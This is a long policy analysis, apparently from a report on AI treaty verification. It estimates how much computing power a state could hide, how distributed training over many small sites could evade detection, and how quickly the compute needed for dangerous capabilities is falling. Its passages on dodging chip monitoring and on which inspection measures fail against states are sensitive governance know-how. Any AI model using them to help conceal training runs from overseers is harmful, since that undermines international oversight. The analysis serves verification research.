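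The plan's supplement on covert projects considers a case in which China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. If both sides acted competently, it estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, so the group thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside it.

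People discussing the plan have quoted several other numbers. These are easier to compare as shares of the world total, which in the scenario is about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

| Estimate | H100e | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Hidden project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median, before later detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
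| Upper end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Chips left untraced in Alexander's summary | 3 million | 1.5% |

The numbers are compatible, but they measure different things. The 1.5 million is the median estimate of what China could divert before the agreement starts, and it doesn't include the chance that someone finds the project afterwards. The 500,000 is the size of the project in one storyline. It is well inside the interval but a third of the median. The group thinks monitors would very likely find even a project of that size. Alexander's 1.5% is close to the upper end of the interval, so it looks more like a cautious limit than a typical outcome.

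Alexander also writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. This doesn't follow from the supplement's estimate, which is a share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had about 9% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. If its share stayed the same, 1.4% of the world's capacity would be about 15% of China's, and the median of 0.75% would be about 8%. American inspectors could therefore miss a noticeable part of China's hardware even if 98.5% of the world's were accounted for.

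The smuggling record offers a rough check on the model. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100e into China in 2025, about 2% of the world's stock at the end of that year. The model's median is three times that amount of hardware but only about a third of that share. The median therefore implies that stricter controls would outweigh the advantages of a well-organised state effort. That seems plausible if manufacturers' records are good and the United States starts tightening its controls well before the agreement. The lower end of the interval, 0.1%, seems optimistic because it is about a twentieth of the 2025 share.

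Intelligence agencies might strongly suspect a violation without having "unambiguous evidence" to prove it to anyone else, as with the alleged Chinese nuclear test of June 2020, which the United States announced more than five years later. So the amount a state could acquire without arousing suspicion is probably smaller than the amount it could acquire without leaving proof.

### Money, suppliers and staff

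A hidden project also has to pay for its chips. At $18,000 per H100e, enough hardware to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in a year would cost about $1.4 billion, and enough for 10²⁶ FLOP about $140 million, not including the building or the power supply. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes financial and procurement intelligence as very well suited to finding hidden projects, even when they use many small sites. It compares the task to enforcing money-laundering laws, where investigators already look for payments that customers have split to avoid reporting limits. Inspectors could likewise audit an organisation they suspected of buying undeclared hardware.

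Hardware for a 10²⁴ FLOP run would cost only about $1.4 million, slightly less than the Chinese universities paid for the chips that C4ADS found. A purchase that small can appear in public records, but monitors couldn't rely on that. A government has more control over its banks and budgets than a private smuggler does, so financial evidence would probably be weaker against a state than against a company. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include financial intelligence.

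Suppliers can notice things that sensors miss. A company that sells servers, transformers or cooling equipment knows what a customer ordered and often where it went, and may have to send technicians to repair it. A manufacturer can sometimes check what happened after a sale, as Nvidia did when it inspected the 2,400-chip order and counted chips at Megaspeed's sites. Both cases still ended up on Epoch AI's list, though the Megaspeed count did reveal a gap.

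Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications, since the people organising a training run have to talk to each other and to their suppliers. Only two of the eight proposals include interception. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how small a facility it could reveal, and governments have good reasons not to publish that figure.

Of these sources, only staff might know what the chips are for. Unlike a satellite, an engineer who worked on a run could tell inspectors its size, the methods used and where the finished model is. Five of the eight proposals include protection for whistleblowers, and four include interviews or recruiting informants. Two would also track where AI researchers work.

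Smaller sites employ fewer people, so they are less likely to be exposed by an insider. Suppose 450 people know about a project, and each has a 1-in-2,000 chance of exposing it in any year. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 20%. With 45 people, it is about 2%. Nobody knows the real chance per person, but it surely depends on how harshly the state punishes informants and how well foreign governments can protect them.

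*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but flood it with noise and disinformation, making human sources more important. It also notes that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate, so meeting those sources could become more dangerous.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that none of these tools alone would defeat a determined state, but that together they could restore the ability to expose a hidden project. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. Neither conclusion comes with a measured detection rate.

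### How the chance of exposure adds up

A project that escapes notice this year can still be found next year. If the chance of exposure is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of exposure within n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If someone has a 20% chance of detecting a project each year, the project's chance of lasting five years undetected is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that someone detects it in that time is therefore about 67%.

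The chances of exposure in different years are unlikely to be independent, because some projects are better hidden than others. Suppose half of them are careless and have a 35% chance of exposure each year, while the other half are careful and have a 5% chance. The average in the first year is still 20%. Over five years, monitors would expose 88% of the careless projects but only 23% of the careful ones. They would expose 56% of all projects, instead of the 67% expected if every project had a 20% chance each year. Most of the projects still hidden would be careful ones, so the average chance of exposure in the sixth year would fall to 9%.

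In the worst case, monitors would find a fifth of all projects in the first year and have no way of finding the others, so the chance of exposure would stay at 20% however long they kept looking. When some projects are harder to find than others, the simple formula always overstates the chance of eventual exposure if it uses the first-year average.

Other connections between one year and the next make detection easier. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier shipments, which is one reason it assumes a higher detection rate for chips than for some other illicit goods. A long project also gives monitors more former employees to learn from and more purchases of replacement parts to notice. The AI Futures Project also expects better technology to help. In its scenario, lie detectors and new ways of auditing AI systems make governments very confident by 2040 that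 no hidden project remains.

Even if the chance of exposure rises each year, exposure may still come too late. If the annual chance started at 10% and rose by five percentage points a year, the chance of exposure within five years would be 68%, almost the same as with a constant 20%. But the chance within the first two years would be only 24%, compared with 36%. For a three-month training run, even a constant 20% a year gives only about a 5% chance of exposure before the run ends, so monitors depend heavily on noticing the purchases and construction that come first.

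The same assumptions affect what governments can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose a government initially sees a 10% chance that a rival has a hidden project. After five years without any evidence, that chance would fall to about 3.5% under the simple formula, 4.7% with the mixture of careless and careful projects, and about 8% in the worst case.

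## Training spread over many small sites

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a training run takes place in one building. But a developer can use distributed training, in which machines at several sites train one model together. If each site is too small for satellites to pick out, a hidden run can use more machines than would fit in any single hidden building.

### Why training usually stays in one place

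Developers usually divide a run by giving many groups of chips identical copies of the model and different pieces of text. Each group calculates how its text would change every parameter. The groups then average their changes, update their copies and start on the next batch. They can repeat this hundreds of thousands of times in a run, each time exchanging about as much data as the model contains.

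An ordinary internet connection can't carry this much traffic. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, trained with about 235,000 updates. Over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits a second, each update would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. A standard connection inside a modern data centre is more than 6,000 times as fast, and a large site has many thousands of them.

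Adding chips makes the problem worse because more data has to move each second. A single site is also easier to maintain.

### Training with fewer exchanges

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Each site starts with the same model and trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. It then sends out only the total change in its parameters since the last exchange. The new shared model is

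new model = old model + step size × average change across sites

and every site starts the next round from there. In practice, developers also carry over part of the change from earlier rounds, which speeds up learning. If the sites take 100 steps between exchanges, they communicate a hundredth as often. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments went up to 500 steps with only a small reduction in performance. Developers can cut the traffic further by compressing the changes.

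The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges because each one learns from different text. Averaging several good changes can give a worse result than using any one of them, and the problem grows with the number of copies.

In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), Horoi, Thérien and colleagues measured this with up to 128 copies, compared with 16 to 20 in earlier studies. They gave every version of a model the same amount of computation and compared its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, with the loss after ordinary training. They also tested their own improved way of averaging the changes. The percentages here come from their published losses.

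| Copies | 178M parameters, DiLoCo | 178M, improved averaging | 512M parameters, DiLoCo | 512M, improved averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.4% | +0.3% | +1.6% | −0.9% |
| 32 | +6.8% | +3.9% | +5.1% | +1.6% |
| 64 | +10.9% | +6.3% | +8.7% | +3.2% |
| 128 | +16.5% | +9.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

These small percentages represent a lot of computation. With ordinary training, the 178-million-parameter model had a loss about 9% higher than the 512-million-parameter one, which took roughly eight times as much computation to train. By that comparison, a 9.7% penalty is like wasting more than four-fifths of the computation.

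Splitting training across several copies of a model seems to reduce performance less when the model is larger. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) found that using eight copies raised the loss by 3.9% for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the 2.4-billion-parameter model did slightly better than with ordinary training.

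From those results, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight worsens the result about as much as cutting the computation by a third. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single site to reach the same result. The same trend gives a factor of about 2.6 for 128 sites, much lower than the factor implied by the small-model results above. Nobody has published a test with both a very large model and hundreds of copies, so how much extra computation such a run would need is unknown.

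Adding sites also raises the loss more than communicating less often does. In Horoi and colleagues' tests of DiLoCo, making the gaps between exchanges eight times longer raised the loss by 2%, while going from 8 copies to 64 raised it by 8%. Newer methods haven't solved this problem. *LACCO* (November 2026) proposes a way to keep training while the updates travel, but its loss still rises by about 7% between 2 copies and 16.

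Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining, because much of the work is the model attempting tasks, and the machines doing this can use a slightly outdated copy of it. INTELLECT-2, a public project, used reinforcement learning to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines generated the model's attempts at tasks, which took four times as much computing power as updating the model.

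### How large the public runs are

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes what still seems to be the largest public pretraining run over the internet. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system scored the contributions and rewarded useful ones. At least 70 participants contributed in total, but never more than 20 in the same round.

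In each round, the participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging and combining their changes to the model, so the chips were computing about 94% of the time. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier public run that trained a model about a seventh the size.

Covenant-72B performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, a model that Meta trained conventionally in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, compared with 65.6% for Meta's model, but was a few points behind on some tests of common sense. Meta trained its model on nearly twice as much text, but Covenant-72B may have had better training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the run over many sites.

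Covenant-72B still took far less computation than frontier models. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 2,000 times as much. The Covenant run was also about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and half the size at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training, though the treaty would have required the run to be monitored.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculated that public runs of this kind had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Recent growth looks slower. INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10²² FLOP in late 2024, and Covenant-72B used eight times as much about 15 months later. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, about the same as frontier training. Another public run, *Agora* (2026), had far more participants, with 330 machines contributing over 40 days, but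 used only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

The size of these projects is weak evidence of what a government could do. Volunteer networks are small mainly because they have trouble attracting enough chips, and a state that already had the chips wouldn't face that problem. Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks will attract enough chips to reach the frontier this decade, but it considers distributed training at that scale technically feasible. Developers haven't yet tested many of the necessary techniques together or on large models.

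Large companies are also developing the method. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections that data centres can often get without building a new network. In the paper's tests, Gemma 4 models trained with the method had an average accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. Google wants to use spare chips wherever they are and to keep a run going when some of them fail.

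### Linking a few very large sites

A company can also spread a run over several big data centres joined by very fast links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, though neither company has published how far apart its data centres were. Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 km apart.

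Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a much larger case, a 10-gigawatt run split among 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would be near gas power plants with spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would connect them. Together they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, roughly 50 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

This plan keeps the ordinary method, in which all the sites exchange updates after every batch. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and the exchange would have to take less than a quarter of a second. A signal would take only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, so distance isn't the main obstacle. The links would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.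 Spreading out the run would lengthen it by at most five days.

Monitors would have little trouble finding these sites. The smallest would draw 300 MW, about 30 times the 10 MW at which satellites can usually detect a site, and crews would have to lay fibre across several states. But monitors would have to add the sites together to estimate the largest possible run. If they counted only the largest building, they would underestimate it by a factor of more than ten, even if they could see every building.

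### What many small sites do to the detection floor

*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* treats frontier computing power as easy to track as long as it stays in large data centres, even if dedicated fibre links many of them. Small sites that need only ordinary internet connections are harder to track. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes from a computer model that a well-funded developer could train models above the thresholds in current laws and draft treaties by combining sites too small to fall under any existing or proposed registration rule, though at extra cost.

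The paper's figures extend far beyond any experiment. Its efficiency formulas come from tests with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of a model, but it applies them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B was a useful check at a larger size, but it used only about 20 copies. The paper treats its general conclusion as robust and its exact numbers as very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also assumes the developer has enough good training data and is willing to train for up to two years.

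A distributed run can also pass a legal threshold and still produce a worse model than a single large data centre would with the same compute. At the top of the range, the paper estimates that a distributed run with the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model only as good as one from a well-planned central run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, partly because small sites limit the model's size. According to the paper, this estimate is too pessimistic in milder cases, because developers often choose smaller models to make them cheaper to use.

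If the general conclusion is right, finding every building above a certain size no longer rules out a run of any particular size. To put an upper limit on a hidden run, monitors would have to count the hidden chips at all sites together and allow for the computation lost by spreading them out. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure of a million unaccounted-for H100e was reassuring partly because nobody could hide that many in one place. Spread over many sites, they could in principle do about 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. If only a sixth of that were useful, the run would still amount to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. This calculation gives a loose upper limit and does not predict how large a hidden run would be.

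The same losses also mean that a distributed project needs more chips. If only a third of the computation is useful, the project needs three times as many chips to finish in the same time, and has to buy, install and repair them in many places. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that a distributed run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about three times as much as a centralised one.

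More sites also give monitors more chances to find one. If each of 100 sites independently has a 1% chance of discovery in a year, monitors have about a 63% chance of finding at least one that year. If the chance per site is 0.1%, that falls to about 10%. Nobody has measured the real chance per site, and it probably falls as sites get smaller and look more like ordinary businesses. Finding a site doesn't prove that it belongs to a larger run.

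### Whether monitoring can still work

Epoch AI concludes that distributed training limits which models governments can regulate, at least if enforcement depends on training in large data centres. It doesn't examine other kinds of enforcement in detail. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* agrees that searching for large buildings would fail, but proposes chip registries, whistleblower programmes and short-notice inspections instead. Scher and colleagues had distributed training in mind when they proposed registering clusters as small as 16 H100e.

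In principle, a register of chips and their owners works whether the chips are in one building or a thousand. The case for one is stronger when a run is less efficient, because the run then needs more chips. However, the register would have to cover most of the world's chips to work in practice. Chips that can prove their own location would help, but manufacturers can't add this feature to many of the chips they have already sold, so older hardware would remain a gap for years.

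Whistleblowers are a promising way to detect this kind of training because a project spread over many sites needs more people than one in a single building. However, the paper gives no staffing figures, and someone who installs or repairs servers may not know what they are for.

Inspectors who found one site might get evidence that led them to the others. Closing that site wouldn't necessarily stop the run, because methods like Google's let training continue after some of the machines are lost. The paper therefore recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time. It cites 18 inspections a year at American and Russian nuclear facilities as a precedent, but a quota of that size would cover only a small part of a network with hundreds of sites.

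*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* also rates, by judgement rather than measurement, how well each measure would work against private groups and against states.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
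| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

The ratings support the paper's optimism about catching companies better than its optimism about governments. The paper doesn't rate any measure highly against a state, and its claim that the measures would work in combination depends on whether they have different weaknesses. A registry and an informant plausibly do, but a government that controls its own chip records can also punish informants and keep inspectors out.

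## How much computation dangerous capabilities require

A government that can find only large clusters needs to know whether small ones could produce anything dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that, as dangerous models came to need less computation to train, the search for hidden sites would be the first part of a treaty to fail, while chip tracking and inspections at known sites would be less affected.

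How soon that happens depends on the capability requirement, which is the training computation needed at a given date to produce a model with a specified dangerous capability. The capability has to be named because a model that is good at breaking into computers may be little use to someone growing a virus, and the date has to be given because better methods reduce the computation needed.

The computation required also depends on the developer's know-how. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month later. GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho. Both companies are among the world's best-funded developers, and a government working from published research might need more computation than either.

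### The first models that developers treated as dangerous

The large AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities and tighten their safeguards when a model reaches a level they set in advance. These decisions are the best public evidence of when a capability first appeared, though the companies rarely say how much computation they used to train the model.

Biology was the first field in which AI companies treated their models as potentially dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. In July OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in the same field, also as a precaution, and did the same for GPT-5 in August. Neither company has published how much computation it used to train these models. Epoch AI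 estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so if GPT-5 took a fifth as much, it used about 10²⁶ FLOP.

OpenAI first applied its "High" label for hacking in February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex. In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it first to organisations that defend widely used software. Neither model has a published figure for training computation. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model it describes as "probably Mythos 5", a later version.

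The evidence on automating AI research comes mostly from Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

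Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold if it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thought the company had already met it.

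| Capability | First models treated as serious | Date | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 | May to August 2025 | About 10²⁶ for GPT-5; none published for the others |
| Offensive hacking | GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Mythos Preview | February to April 2026 | None published; a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a later Mythos |
| Automating AI research | Anthropic's models of July 2026 | July 2026 | None published |

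A range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP seems plausible for both of the last two rows, though it is little more than a guess. McCandlish stated that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the most capable models may be the exceptions.

These numbers could overestimate or underestimate the computation required. The companies were trying to build the best general model they could, and someone who wanted only the dangerous capabilities might have needed less. But the biology decisions were precautionary. If those models couldn't have helped a novice make a weapon, the requirement in 2025 was above 10²⁶.

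### Specialised biological models

Chatbots might help a would-be attacker by explaining procedures and answering questions. Other, far smaller models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and biologists use them to predict what a sequence does or to design a new one.

EvolutionaryScale trained its protein model ESM3 in 2024 with about 10²⁴ FLOP. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. The first Evo had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion letters, which took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. A cluster of 100 H100s could do that in about four days, and it is several thousand times less computation than GPT-5 took.

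In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. These viruses don't infect people, and Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Such a model's abilities depend heavily on its training data, so the amount of computation used to train it is a less reliable indicator of its danger than it would be for a chatbot.

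Specialised models mainly help people who already know a lot of biology, because someone still has to choose a sensible design and make it work in a laboratory. The capability they provide differs from the one that worried Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and it requires much less computation. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how much it requires. The 2023 US executive order accounted for the difference by setting the computation threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its main one.

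### A measured example of the fall

OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when it came out in March 2023. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, which scored 85.3%. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3, a 2020 model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, which required about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

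So the computation needed for roughly that score fell by a factor of nearly 70 in 29 months, or almost sixfold a year. OpenAI's reported chip time gives a similar total for gpt-oss-20b. But the comparison somewhat favors the newer model, which reasons at length before answering and so uses more computation per question. MMLU's questions had also been on the internet for years by 2025, and some may have been in the training data.

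On the other hand, the small model scored about 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4 had scored below 40%. The computation needed to match GPT-4 on GPQA must therefore have fallen by more than a factor of 70. How quickly the requirement falls depends a good deal on the ability measured.

If the computation needed falls by a factor of R each year, then

requirement after t years = requirement today ÷ Rᵗ

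A requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to about 10²⁵ in two years if R were 3, and to 10²⁴ if R were 10.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers call this fall algorithmic progress, although it also includes gains from better data. In the best-known estimate, published in 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023. Their estimate covers only pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical review from February 2026, lists three similar figures, with halving times of six to eight months. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the computation needed falls about fourfold a year.

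Several newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right, so it is hard to compare an old model with a new one directly. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty:

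score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to all the scores at once puts every model on the same scale, even models that never took the same test. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The researchers could then ask how much training computation a given capability took in different years.

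Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method. For each level on an index of ten tests, Scher identified successive records for the least computation used to reach it, and drew a line through them over time. The median line implied that the computation needed fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average implied nearly 60-fold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated a lower figure with a statistical model. The table shows these results, most of which Epoch AI collected.

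| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, forecast for the following year | All training | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

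*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to about 10²⁵ at the slowest rate and 3 × 10²² at the fastest.

Part of the trouble is that few models have reliable figures for both performance and computation. Trend lines fitted to only two or three models can be absurdly steep. Grok 4 and GPT-5, released a month apart, would imply that the computation required falls fivefold each month, or by a factor of 5¹² (244 million) each year. Scher's individual trend lines implied yearly reductions ranging from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

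A commenter on Scher's post argued that the results depended on inefficient models such as Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had used extra computation to make up for weaker methods. Scher excluded both models and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The commenter expected a model with the performance of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in September 2025, to need about 3 × 10²³ a year later, a reduction by a factor of 13, which is not far from Scher's forecast of 20.

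The statistical models have weaknesses too. Anson Ho admits assuming in one of them that every company has equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Whitfill calculated that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

Around 10 times a year seems a reasonable estimate for now, with 3 times as a cautious lower figure. The older estimate leaves out most of what companies have learned about training after pretraining, so it is probably too low for capabilities that depend on those methods.

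### Whether progress depends on large runs

Much of the measured progress may come from a few discoveries that work best at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two of them. The first was replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The second was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

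In the experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. No experiment used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this estimate assumes the trend continues over a further 100,000-fold increase in computation.

If that pattern holds, developers got much of their "yearly progress" by building bigger clusters, which let them get more out of methods they already had. A project limited to a small cluster would gain less. Whitfill and colleagues treat spending on computation as the driver of better methods, so in their model, slower growth in spending means methods improve more slowly. A treaty that capped large runs might therefore slow the fall in the amount of computation dangerous capabilities require, even without a ban on research.

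But there is evidence against relying on dangerous capabilities to require a lot of computation. Epoch AI points out that models improved a lot in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is probably the reason. Companies now spend billions of dollars on data, much of it practice tasks for reinforcement learning and text written by AI models. A small project could also use good data if it could get it.

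### Learning from stronger models

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student doesn't have to learn everything from raw text, because the teacher's outputs already contain much of what it needs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training computation.

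Figures for a distilled model normally leave out the computation used to train its teacher. This makes sense for a project that can use someone else's teacher, but would be misleading for one that had to train its own. One commenter on Scher's post suggested that gpt-oss-20b could be a distilled model, in which case 3 × 10²³ FLOP would not have been enough to train it in a world without larger models.

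Distillation can do little to advance the frontier, because it needs a teacher model that already has the capability. It has more effect on how quickly others catch up. Under a treaty, the computation a hidden run needed would depend partly on which strong models were already available when the treaty began, and governments can't withdraw a model that people around the world have downloaded.

### Computation after pretraining and at the time of use

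Developers have also moved more of the work to later stages. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, became common from late 2024. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes them as being as big an improvement as the Transformer was on some tests. On two sets of science and maths questions, early reasoning models did about as well as ordinary models trained with ten times the computation.

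In 2023 Davidson and colleagues found that individual improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use software tools, usually helped as much as multiplying the training computation by 5 to 30. The gains from different improvements don't all add together, and some may overlap. Still, a model can become more dangerous after its main training run without anything resembling another large run.

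Some methods reduce the computation needed for training by using more when the model runs. A smaller model that thinks for longer, or tries a problem many times, may match a larger one that answers immediately. The extra expense matters to a commercial service with millions of users, but probably not to someone who wants to do one harmful thing. Scher argues that today's tasks cost so little to run that someone could afford a catastrophic one even at many times the price.

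### Reaching a capability first, and repeating it

The first developer to reach a capability doesn't know which methods will work, and has to pay for failed experiments as well as the final run. A later developer knows that the capability is possible, and may also be able to learn from published papers, former employees of the first developer, and a stronger model. Scher calls the later developer's progress "catching up" and treats it separately from progress at the frontier.

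Catching up to existing capabilities and reaching new ones can progress at very different speeds. Scher's figures of 16 to 60 times a year are for catching up, so using them to predict when a company will reach an entirely new capability would probably be too optimistic. They are more relevant to a monitor looking for a hidden project that is trying to copy an existing model. But they describe the most efficient developer in the world at each date. A secret project with less experience would be less efficient, perhaps by a factor of five, as xAI was compared with OpenAI in 2025.

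A state that wanted a capability nobody had yet would need closer to the amount of computation used in frontier training runs. Nobody can measure the amount needed in advance, because there is no earlier model to compare with.

### Whether progress sped up in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence that methods are now improving faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

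METR's main measure of Anthropic's models was an index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it.

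This last point matters for the capability requirement. Suppose training computation grows by a factor of c each year, and better methods make each operation worth a times as much. Together they multiply what researchers call effective compute by c × a. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace means multiplying by (c × a)² each year. And if c hasn't changed, the methods have to supply

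(c × a)² ÷ c = c × a²

With c = 5, the trend for frontier models, methods would now be improving 45-fold a year instead of threefold if a = 3, and 500-fold if a = 10. If the true speed-up is only 1.4, the same calculation gives about 9-fold for a = 3 and 48-fold for a = 10. Cotra makes a similar argument and estimates that the growth rate of these gains, on a logarithmic scale, must have risen by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.

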